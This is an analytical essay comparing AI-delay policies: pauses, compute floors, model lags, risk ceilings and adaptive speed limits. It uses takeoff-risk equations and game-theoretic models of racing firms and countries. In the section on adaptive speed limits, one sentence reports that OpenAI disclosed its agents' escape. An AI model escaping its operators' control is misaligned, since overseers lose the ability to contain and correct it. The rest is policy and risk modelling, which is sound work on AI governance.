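| Ceiling on monthly risk | 10.5 points | rise of 24 to fall of 74 |
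| Lag: capability research may use only older models | 6.8 points | rise of 12 to fall of 36 |

Compute floors, which slow development without stopping it, do better than the pause with safety research in eight of the ten versions. The slowdown itself may not be the reason, because the two rules also lead to different amounts of safety research. The floors raise its share of compute from 5 to 25 percent for all 30 months, while the pause raises it to 55 percent for only a year.

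By Gan's equations, the floors produce as much safety knowledge as about 49 months of research at the usual 5 percent share, while the pause produces as much as about 38 months. The takeoff period is also shorter after the pause, because development resumes with more compute.

The floors reduce risk in two ways. Limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, with the usual amount of safety research, lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, as in the earlier table. Without any delay, raising safety research to 25 percent, as the safety floor does, lowers the risk by 29 points. These two reductions add up to nearly the floors' full effect, so about half of that effect comes from more safety research rather than from slowing down.

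The pause does better than the floors when safety research is half or a quarter as productive as Gan assumes. At a quarter, the pause lowers the risk by 20.8 points and the floors by 15.3. When research achieves little, the danger of extra time with AI matters more, and an early pause adds that time when the system is least dangerous.

If safety research achieves nothing, compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 points because developers spend longer at every level. By the same equations, an even slowdown adds about 9 points, and a pause at the start adds less than 1 if development then resumes at its old pace. The lag adds 16.8 points.

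The lag does so badly because it slows development most after capability has risen quickly. An AI model from 21 months ago is only slightly worse at research than the newest one early on, but much worse late in the takeoff period, so most of the delay comes when the most dangerous systems are running.

The delay from a risk ceiling also comes late. The ceiling increases total risk in four of the ten versions, including those where safety research is weak or half of its results lose their value. But it lowers total risk by 74 points, the most of any rule, when safety research becomes more productive as compute grows. The ceiling's effect therefore depends on conditions that regulators don't know when they write the rule.

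The length of the delay also becomes uncertain if regulators set the ceiling in advance and keep it fixed. If safety research turns out to be half as productive as they expected, the ceiling delays AI by 25 months instead of 12. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months. Compute floors and pauses delay AI by the same amount however productive safety research is, so a regulator with a strict twelve-month limit can rely on them to stay within it.

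### Why compute floors act like an early delay

Compute floors apply throughout the takeoff period, but about eleven of the twelve months of delay they cause fall in the lower half of the capability range. Gan's formula for arrival dates shows how quickly the delay builds up. At a constant share of compute, growth in compute doubles the speed of research every twelve months, a growth rate of γ = 0.0578 a month. The total research capacity developers have accumulated by month t is then proportional to e^(γt) − 1.

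Reducing capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute divides its speed by M = √(50/7.7), or about 2.55. To reach a given level of capability, developers need 2.55 times as much of this accumulated capacity as they would at full speed. If they would have reached the level at month t₀, they now reach it at month

t = (1/γ) · ln[1 + M(e^(γt₀) − 1)]

At full speed, developers reach the middle of the capability range at month 15.1. Then e^(γt₀) − 1 is 1.39, multiplying by M gives 3.54, and the formula gives month 26.2. Developers have therefore used 11.1 of the twelve months of delay by the midpoint. The same calculation gives the following delays for other capability levels.

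| Share of the capability range covered | Month at full speed | Month with floors | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 6.0 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| One-quarter | 11.0 | 20.5 | 9.5 |
| One-half | 15.1 | 26.2 | 11.1 |
| Three-quarters | 17.0 | 28.7 | 11.7 |
| All | 18.0 | 30.0 | 12.0 |

More than half of the delay occurs in the first tenth of the range. At the start, each stage takes 2.55 times as long as at full speed. By the end, developers reach each level a year late, with four times as much compute as they would have had at full speed, and each stage takes only 1.27 times as long.

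Compute floors spread delay more evenly than an early pause but less evenly than a steady slowdown. Without extra safety research, they leave a 47 percent risk, which also falls between the risks left by the other two. Their success in Gan's comparison therefore partly supports early delay, not steady progress. To slow the later stages as much as the early ones, regulators would have to keep lowering the share of compute for capability research.

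### Reducing risk without delay

With the safety floor, developers may not need a delay at all. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of extra compute for safety research. If the compute comes from serving customers, they get less service but every capability still arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers wait longer for better AI. That delay gives researchers more time to prepare for each level of capability, but it also keeps weaker systems in operation longer.

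In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Taking safety compute only from customers lowers the risk from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. Of the rules Gan tested that also slow capability research, the best lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, taking safety compute from customers lowers it to 14 percent.

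With this limit on lost services, almost all of the achievable benefit comes from safety research rather than delay. This changes if customers can give up more. Each further cut in their compute hurts more than the last, so slowing capability research becomes the less harmful way to free up compute for safety research.

The answer also depends on how useful the compute from capability research would be once the takeoff period ends. If customers can use it immediately, they lose a lot when the period ends late. If it consists of specialised training facilities that can't serve them, they lose much less from a delay. The current split of compute spending matters too. In Gan's calculation, taking safety compute from capability research causes a smaller loss once that research has more than 64 percent of all compute. One frontier developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 percent of its compute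 spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

Under the basic assumptions, developers should do relatively more of the extra safety research early, when the services to customers that they give up are worth least and they can use what they learn to protect every later system. It can therefore make sense to concentrate safety work early even without a pause.

### Speed limits that adapt to new information

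All the rules so far fix how the delay is used before anyone has seen how dangerous the new systems are. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models regulators who can respond to what they learn. In the model, people learn about a technology by using more of it and by waiting. Using more of it may reveal a danger too late, because the technology can't be scaled back, while waiting postpones its benefits. Belrose's argument is about learning through use, whereas many supporters of a pause hope to learn by waiting.

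Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives a regulator the best worst-case result in a model where a company decides how fast to expand the technology. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company will learn or how far the company's interests differ from society's.

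The regulator sets the limit at each date to the level to which it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It updates the limit as it learns more. The company may go more slowly, as it would if it privately learned something alarming, and the proof shows that society then does at least as well as if the company had gone up to the limit. This is the only rule with the best worst-case result that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

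The result doesn't favour a slowdown over a pause, despite its name. The maximum can stay level for a year and then rise, which is a pause, or it can rise a little every month. The result does count against fixing the shape of the delay in advance. A regulator that has promised to end a pause after twelve months may learn in the eleventh that the next system is dangerous, and one that has planned a slow, steady rise may learn that it should stop. But the model includes no rival and no limit on total delay, so it can't show how to hold back part of a twelve-month delay in case such news arrives.

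Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider waiting as a way to gain time for safety research. In their model, a dangerous technology becomes safe at some rate while people work on it, and they assume that this rate stays the same or falls as scale increases. This assumption contradicts the view that safety research speeds up close to dangerous AI, and it gives the regulator a reason to wait early. Their theorem still holds with this addition, but the best path for the limit depends on how quickly the technology becomes safe at each scale.

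In June 2026, they judged that the 2023 call for a six-month pause looked premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. A month later, OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator could then have kept the maximum unchanged until investigators understood what had happened.

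## Does faster progress after a pause cancel its benefit?

In the last comparison, the risk of catastrophe was 40 percent with an early pause and 54 percent with an even slowdown, assuming that developers resume at their old pace after a pause. They would probably go faster, because they would have more chips and better methods than when they stopped. The extra chips alone raise the risk with an early pause to 52 percent under Gan's equations. That increase cancels about a third of the pause's benefit and nearly all of its advantage over the even slowdown.

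### What builds up during a pause

Chips accumulate during a pause, and researchers may keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. Calero argues that cheaper computation and better methods make the first large training run after a pause more profitable, so investors put more money into it than they would have before.

How much builds up depends on what the restraint limits.

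| What the restraint limits | Chips | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | Keep accumulating | Keep improving, but nobody can try them at full scale |
| All research compute | Keep accumulating, but serve customers | Improve more slowly |
| Chip production | Accumulate slowly or not at all | Keep improving |

A ban on large training runs leaves most research untouched. Calero cites an estimate that the final training run for a model took only about 10 percent of one company's research compute in one year. Developers could use the other 90 percent to improve their algorithms throughout the pause. Calero would therefore limit total research compute and keep a cap on single training runs as a backstop, in case a company put its whole allowance into one huge model.

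Limiting chip production would stop the hardware from building up, but Calero rejects this because it would also hurt the many safe uses of chips.

### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Calero objects to a short early pause mainly because it delays every level of AI capability by the same six or twelve months, so researchers get no more time in the critical window, where preparation achieves most. If progress then rebounds and capability is still catching up when it enters the window, researchers get less time there than they would have had without a pause.

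A restraint lengthens the time capability spends in the window only if it still applies during that time. For example, a regulator could cap the size of training runs before capability enters the window, then raise the cap slowly until capability has left it.

We can use Gan's scenario to quantify this if we take the critical window to be the upper half of the capability range. In the third row below, developers go back to using half of their compute for capability research, and their compute has kept growing during the pause.

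| Use of the twelve months | Months in the upper half of the range |
|---|---|
| No delay | 2.9 |
| Early pause, old pace afterward | 2.9 |
| Early pause, then a rebound | 2.1 |
| Even slowdown | 4.9 |
| Pause at the halfway point, then a rebound | 13.5 |

With an early pause, researchers therefore lose almost a month of the time Calero values most. A pause inside the window gives them far more time than the slowdown does, but they spend twelve of the 13.5 months with a single level of AI, and AI then advances through the rest of the range in six weeks.

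Calero expects a longer or stricter restraint to cause a bigger rebound. Calero also expects the rebound to affect the window less if the restraint ends well before it, because the overhang has time to run out. A slowdown builds up a smaller overhang than a full stop of the same length, since developers use some of the new chips and methods as they go.

### When a rebound reduces risk

Calero values time with strong AI because people can use it to prepare. But that time also adds state hazard, so moving through the last stages faster can reduce risk. Gan isolates this effect by assuming that safety research achieves nothing.

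As in the formula for compute floors, the research capacity that developers have accumulated by month t at full speed is proportional to e^(γt) − 1, where γ is 0.0578. A pause of δ months that starts in month z costs them this much capacity:

C = e^(γz) · (e^(γδ) − 1)

They have to make up C before they reach any later level. If they would have reached a level in month t₀, they now reach it in month

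t = (1/γ) · ln(e^(γt₀) + C)

For a twelve-month pause at the start, C is 1. The table shows how far behind schedule developers are at each level after this pause, and how fast they are moving compared with full speed at that level.

| Share of the range covered | Months late | Speed compared with full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 2.0 times |
| One-quarter | 7.4 | 1.5 times |
| One-half | 6.1 | 1.4 times |
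| Three-quarters | 5.5 | 1.4 times |
| All | 5.2 | 1.4 times |

Compute quadruples during the pause, which doubles the speed of research when the pause ends. Developers then make up more than half of the lost time, so AI that outperforms top experts arrives only 5.2 months late. The pause still uses the whole twelve-month budget, because the budget counts the largest delay. As Calero expects, the rebound fades further from the pause, but some of it remains at the end.

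The change in total hazard is the danger of waiting minus the danger that developers avoid by moving faster afterward:

ΔH = δ · h(F*) − ∫ h(F) · t₀′(F) · C / (e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

Here F* is the capability at which they pause, h(F) is the monthly state hazard, and t₀′(F) is the time a unit of capability takes at full speed. The integral runs from F* to the end of the range. The fraction in it is the share of t₀′(F) that the rebound saves. This share falls from one-half just after an early pause to about one-quarter at the end of the range.

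A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard during the pause but removes 0.201 later, because it adds time with the weakest AI and removes time with the strongest. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody has learned anything about safety. A later pause removes about as much hazard but adds more while it lasts, and a pause that starts at month 12.8 or later raises the overall risk. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the early pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 points.

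This result holds only if state hazard rises with capability. If every level of AI were equally dangerous to operate, a pause would add to the danger by making the takeoff period end later.

It also needs step hazard to be proportional to speed, so that catching up doesn't add to the total hazard. If step hazard grows with the square of speed, catching up after an early pause adds 0.287 to the total in the same equations, more than the faster crossing removes, and the risk rises from 75 to about 78 percent. The early pause stops helping once the exponent on speed reaches about 1.6.

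### How much benefit remains when safety research works

If safety research does work, a rebound leaves researchers less time to learn. After an early pause, the takeoff period ends in month 23 instead of month 30, so they have nearly seven months less to prepare for the most dangerous AI. The next table shows the risks calculated from Gan's equations, assuming that 5 percent of compute goes to safety research throughout and that step hazard is proportional to speed.

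| Use of the twelve months | Risk if developers resume at the old pace | Risk with a rebound |
|---|---|---|
| Pause at the start | 40% | 52% |
| Pause halfway through the range | 67% | 65% |
| Pause three-quarters of the way through | 90% | 90% |

Faster progress does the most harm after the early pause, because that pause would otherwise reduce risk the most. After a pause halfway through the range, faster progress slightly lowers the risk, because developers spend less time with very dangerous AI.

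With the rebound included, the early pause is no longer the best of the simple plans, because holding capability research to 7.7 percent of compute leaves a lower risk, 47 percent. That limit and the even slowdown both last until the takeoff period ends, so the risk estimates don't include any rebound after them. They would include the rebound after a slowdown that ended halfway through the period.

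The rebound matters less if developers move their research compute to safety during the pause. An early pause then leaves a risk of 15 percent without a rebound and about 20 percent with one. Most of the protection in this case comes from what researchers learn during the pause, which faster progress afterward doesn't undo.

### How large would a rebound be?

Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, which is close to recent growth rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

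The effect of extra compute on the speed of progress is less certain. Gan assumes that ten times as much compute makes research about 3.2 times as fast. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would make a takeoff about five times as fast, according to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). If compute grows three- to fivefold during a twelve-month pause, research would resume at 1.7 to 2.2 times its old speed under Gan's assumption, and at 2.2 to 3.1 times under the AI Futures Project's estimate.

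Longer pauses could lead to much larger rebounds. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) proposes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Software progress stops in about 2030 while compute keeps growing, by a factor of about 100 by 2033 and another 100 by 2040. Forethought calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. If it broke down in 2040, the takeoff might take a day. Developers could also immediately start using algorithms they had discovered during the agreement but weren't allowed to use.

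A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that some steps take time however much compute is available. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of an experiment, more chips won't shorten the wait. To compress a year of progress into a day, they would have to avoid almost every such wait. The objection is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, but it matters less for a twelve-month pause, after which progress might be two or three times as fast.

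Algorithmic progress during a pause could add to the rebound, but people disagree about how much a pause would slow it. According to Astral Codex Ten, a pause on large models would slow it only very slightly. Calero thinks that many advances appear only at large scale. For instance, training models to reason step by step would not have worked on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, however much compute researchers had spent on experiments. If Calero is right, developers would have plenty of chips after a training ban but fewer proven methods for using them.

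How bad a rebound would be also depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. Forethought points out that if a takeoff is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one can't make matters much worse. If the risk is 10 percent because a compute shortage would prevent a sudden takeoff, stockpiling compute during the pause could create a new danger.

Forethought therefore leans toward having governments halt the growth of compute and let software improve slowly, which is the opposite of Plan A. Adding data centres later is easier than persuading countries to destroy them. The drawback is that progress through larger models may be safer, because developers could keep using models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth of compute, provided countries prepare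 measures in advance to limit it again if the agreement fails.

### Have other technologies rebounded?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for past cases in which outside events stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and progress then caught up. It searched several hundred graphs and found no good example.

The closest case was the land speed record. It barely rose from 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though it didn't quite return to its earlier trend. Progress in optical cables also stopped and then caught up, but the reason was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together.

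AI Impacts suggests that investors and skilled workers leave a field when governments restrict it, and that suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a major customer. Jet engines kept improving after racing cars stopped using them because racing cars were a tiny part of the market. But AI developers buy a large share of advanced chips, so a long pause could slow chip development too.

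A reader of AI Impacts replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the lack of past examples is weaker evidence about AI.

Calero expects chips and algorithms to advance at their usual pace through a six-month pause, but thinks a five-year limit on research compute would reduce demand enough to slow hardware as well. Because chips are scarce now, customers might use the ones researchers gave up, which would keep demand for new chips high. Developers could take the chips back for research when the pause ended. For a twelve-month pause, it is therefore safer to plan for most of the usual growth in compute than to count on investors leaving.

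### Ending a pause gradually

Regulators can prevent much of the rebound by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research after the pause, as in Gan's learn-then-replay policy. A limit of 12.5 percent keeps developers at their old pace after a twelve-month pause, and the limit would be 25 percent after a six-month pause. The table applies Gan's equations to a twelve-month pause at the start, during which 5 percent of compute goes to safety research and the rest serves customers.

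| Share for capability research after the pause | End of the takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.2 months late | 52% |
| 25% | 8.4 months late | 46% |
| 12.5% | 12 months late | 40% |

All three use the same twelve-month budget. The stricter limits only stop developers from making up the lost time. But regulators would have to keep the limit in place until the end of the takeoff period. If they raised the share from 12.5 to 50 percent in one step, research would immediately go twice as fast, possibly at a much more dangerous level of AI.

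Calero suggests several ways to avoid a sudden speedup after a restraint. Regulators can raise a cap on a schedule published in advance, adjusting it as they learn more, and companies can earn a higher cap by showing that they can handle faster progress safely. A tax on research compute weakens by itself, because companies become willing to pay more as their algorithms improve. Regulators could also keep a restraint until AI progress slows naturally, for instance because training runs reach physical limits, but that might take far longer than twelve months.

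In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, Belrose argued that a pause would be difficult to end gradually because political pressure to end it would mount as countries outside it caught up. AI Impacts expects a gradual exit, because governments seldom repeal restrictions completely. When American scientists ended a temporary ban on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975, they replaced it with strict guidelines, and the rules have remained tighter than before the ban. Those scientists didn't face a rival country about to overtake them, so Belrose's warning seems more relevant to a pause that has used up the whole lead over other countries. Regulators with a twelve-month lead who paused for only nine months would have some time left for a slower exit.

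## How do rival companies and countries respond to each kind of delay?

A company or country that slows down alone can delay only by as much as its lead before a rival overtakes it. If a company is six months ahead and pauses for four months today, it can pause for only two more months later. Once a rival overtakes it, the company can no longer delay the most capable AI, because someone else is building it.

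In *How to think about slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman (2023) used this idea to judge who should slow down and when. The answers depend on how much time passes before AI can cause a catastrophe, how much of that time is crunch time, how careful the frontier companies are, and how willing they are to coordinate.

| Who slows down | Who gains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One careful company, now | Less careful rivals, which take over the frontier | Bad |
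| All leading companies, now | Companies just behind them, including foreign ones | Bad |
| All leading companies, in crunch time | Everyone, if the leaders stay ahead | Great |
| Everyone equally | Everyone, and no company gains on another | Great |

When one careful company slows down alone, dangerous AI arrives only slightly later, because its rivals carry on. When all the leaders slow down now, the delay is longer, but they use up the lead they will need when dangerous AI is close. Stein-Perlman would rather they save that lead until then, and use it to wait until another month of waiting is as risky as going ahead. A strong global treaty comes closest to slowing everyone equally, but if it collapsed, more companies and countries might be near the frontier than before.

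This advice depends on people recognising crunch time. Stein-Perlman expected to see it coming about a year in advance, when AI systems showed nearly dangerous capabilities. One commenter thought it had already begun with GPT-4, and that the United States had time for a moratorium because it was one to two years ahead. Another objected that the scenarios describe end states and leave out the negotiations that would shape them.

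### Why companies race although they share the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies the takeoff model to three competing companies. Each devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research throughout the takeoff period. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one of them wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning it. A company with a one-year lead over two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

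A company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle:

hurdle for a racing company = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

hurdle under a common rule = r

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing hurdle is 0.0825 and the common hurdle is 0.0025. A racing company will therefore wait only if a month of delay removes 33 times as much danger as the common hurdle requires.

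The prize accounts for most of this difference. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, but that effect and discounting together raise the hurdle only to 0.0075. A rule that applies to every company removes both distortions, because the companies all finish at the same time and no company's chance of winning changes.

| Situation | Compute share for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
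|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One drops to 0.06% and the others respond | 35% for the others | 20 months for the others | 57% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One company's restraint achieves about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. This fits Stein-Perlman's low opinion of one company slowing down alone, although in Gan's model the rivals do slow down a little. A voluntary promise by all three to keep to the common share wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

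The size of these effects depends on Gan's choice of κ, which makes the three companies race at exactly the 50 percent share in the basic scenario. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common hurdle, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4 percent.

Companies in Gan's model can't choose a temporary pause, but their behavior suggests what they would do after one. When safety research is 25 percent more productive, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent because going fast has become less dangerous. In the cases Gan tests with more productive safety research, this faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. Companies might respond the same way to what researchers learn during a pause. A speed limit that lasts until the end of the takeoff period would prevent this.

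The same problem limits rules that cover only safety. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, if companies keep racing, raising every company's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent. If they also follow a common rule on speed, the risk is 4 percent.

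### When companies would slow down without a government

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold marks how capable AI can be without any risk of disaster, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. Once the leading company's AI is above the threshold, a disaster can permanently end both companies' profits. The chance of disaster stays the same or rises as that AI gets further above the threshold.

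A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. The parameter λ measures how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward. The main result describes which behaviour the companies can sustain, meaning that neither gains by departing from it.

| Danger of racing | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but no lasting restraint |
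| λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth both companies get when they race instead of moving at the threshold speed. If the danger is smaller than that, racing is worth the danger. The upper limit is the growth a company gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. Slowing down against such a rival is worthwhile only if the danger is above that limit.

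In the middle range, the outcome depends on what the companies expect each other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead could slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down too, the leader does better by slowing down. If the rival will race regardless, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down for a while and 0.3448 from racing, so it races. With a temporary pause, it would gain a short period of safety but lose its lead.

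If the companies are already above the threshold, pacing starts with a pause. With g = ½, a leader whose AI is six months of full-speed progress above the threshold has to wait twelve months for safety to catch up. If the companies are too far above it, they lose more by waiting than they gain, so they race permanently. Voluntary restraint is therefore easier to start before capability is far ahead of safety.

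Under the same assumptions, if both companies start at the threshold with twelve months of delay available, a pause and a speed limit each keep them safe for 24 months. If they pause for twelve months, the threshold moves six months of progress ahead of them, and they can then race for another twelve months before they reach it. If they move at half speed, they stay at the threshold and use up half a month of delay each month, so the delay lasts 24 months. For other values of g, a budget of B months keeps them safe for B/(1 − g) months with either plan.

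The companies would prefer the speed limit, because they would have better AI to sell for almost the whole 24 months. At month 12 they would be six months further along than with a pause. This assumes that safety improves at the same speed no matter how capable the AI that researchers can study is. If safety research is faster with more capable AI, the speed limit has a further advantage.

A speed limit with no end date is also easier to sustain by threat. Each company can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race forever if it does. If both expect to race anyway after a twelve-month pause, that threat weakens as the end of the pause approaches.

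Secrecy weakens all of these arrangements. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that see each other's progress only when a model is released. A company that races in secret for six months gains three months on a rival moving at half speed and six on one that has paused. In the middle range of danger, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short enough. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress earlier.

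### How long a leading country can stop

A leading country that stops can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, so as it gets closer, it has less to learn and must rely on its own slower research.

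In a simplified version with constant speeds, let G be the gap in capability, a the follower's own research speed, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. The time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped is

T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

If the follower is six months behind when the leader pauses and takes twelve months to catch up, about 80 percent of its progress at the start of the pause comes from the leader. It closes about 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

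In this version, a leader that resumes at full speed after a stop regains some of the lead it lost, so a lead is less like a fixed stock than Stein-Perlman assumed. Spreading out the delay therefore protects the lead. The table applies Gan's formula to an 18-month path with twelve months of delay, assuming the leader returns to its old speed after each stop.

| Use of the twelve months | Shortest catch-up time along the way |
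|---|---|
| Single pause | 0 months |
| Four three-month stops, evenly spaced in time | 6 months |
| Even slowdown | 8 months |

After a single twelve-month pause, the leader has no time left to deal with surprises. With the even slowdown, it could still stop for eight months if researchers found something alarming near the end. In this version, a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research never loses its lead.

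Governments can also lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's full scenario, in which progress accelerates, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting chip sales, raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. In Gan's model, the race among companies in one country would end if they published every discovery immediately, because none of them could get ahead. However, publishing would also help the foreign follower.

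### Why delaying late helps a racing rival

A monthly risk ceiling makes the leading country's AI safer but raises global risk, because it lets the follower catch up while both countries have highly capable AI. Other rules that delay AI late in its development can have the same effect.

The next table comes from Gan's full scenario, in which the follower never slows down.

| Leader's policy | Shortest catch-up time | Global risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
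|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months | 80% | 67 points | 13 points |
| Twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research | 0 months | 29% | 19 points | 10 points |
| Compute floors, with 5% for capability research | 4.5 months | 41% | 11 points | 31 points |
| Lag: research may use only older models | 3.9 months | 87% | 51 points | 36 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 1.5 months | 97% | 49 points | 47 points |

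The lag also delays the leader late in development. It lowers the risk from the leader's AI alone from 75 to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent. The risk from the follower's AI roughly triples under both the lag and the ceiling.

Compute floors do much better than these two rules because they spread the delay over the takeoff period, with most of it early, and increase safety research. The floor in the table delays the leader by about 15 months, so the comparison with the twelve-month pause is inexact. A stricter floor can increase risk. If it leaves the leader only 0.85 percent of its compute for capability research, the leader takes 47 months to finish, and the global risk rises to 67 percent, almost all of it from the follower.

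The early pause leaves the least risk in the table even though the follower catches up, because the leader resumes with more compute and finishes first. This result assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, perhaps through a defensive intervention. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes, the risk is 94 percent with the pause and 86 percent with the compute floors.

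A slower takeoff would also change the best date to start a pause. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the best pause for a leader with a racing rival starts in month 14.8 and leaves a global risk of 49 percent.

### How large is the American lead?

Estimates of the lead vary widely. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, with a catch-up time of about a year, but both figures are judgements. In September 2026, President Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and that some people put the lead at two years, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He cited no measurement, and gave the lead as a reason not to slow down or share technology with China.

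Other observers see a smaller gap. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. American models' share of the text OpenRouter handled fell from about 70 to 30 percent in a year. But this drop mostly reflects price and is weak evidence of who has the strongest model.

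If catching up always takes twice as long as the lead, as in Gan's main case, the AI Futures Project's estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead would let the United States stop alone for 8 to 16 months before being caught. Trump's estimate of one to two years would allow two to four years. A twelve-month pause would therefore be much safer for the United States under Trump's figures than under the AI Futures Project's.

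### Why a long joint pause becomes harder to hold

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and they can wait longer than the leader could alone. Gan finds that if safety research continues in both, the global risk is 27 percent after a 12-month joint pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. But if the first country to finish doesn't end the danger from the other, the global risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

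Each country would still be tempted to advance in secret. Gan illustrates this with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and the other gets 0.6. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own development and both get 1.0.

Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time is about 32 percent. Monitoring doesn't have to be nearly perfect, but inspectors have to find the secret program before it overtakes the other country. If they have w months to do so, and m is the average number of times a month that they would find it, cheating doesn't pay when

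m ≥ 0.383 / w

Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a larger reduction than that. The agreement therefore needs w to be at least 6.89 months.

The available time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret program that starts later can close it faster.

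| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, the burden of monitoring strong enough to prevent cheating outweighs the benefit of cooperation, and at least one country would rather race. Gan calls this limit the agreement's clock. These dates come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. Different assumptions change them considerably.

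| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

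Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable to both countries. With half the monitoring cost, the limit is 31.8 months because a cheater no longer has time to catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends.

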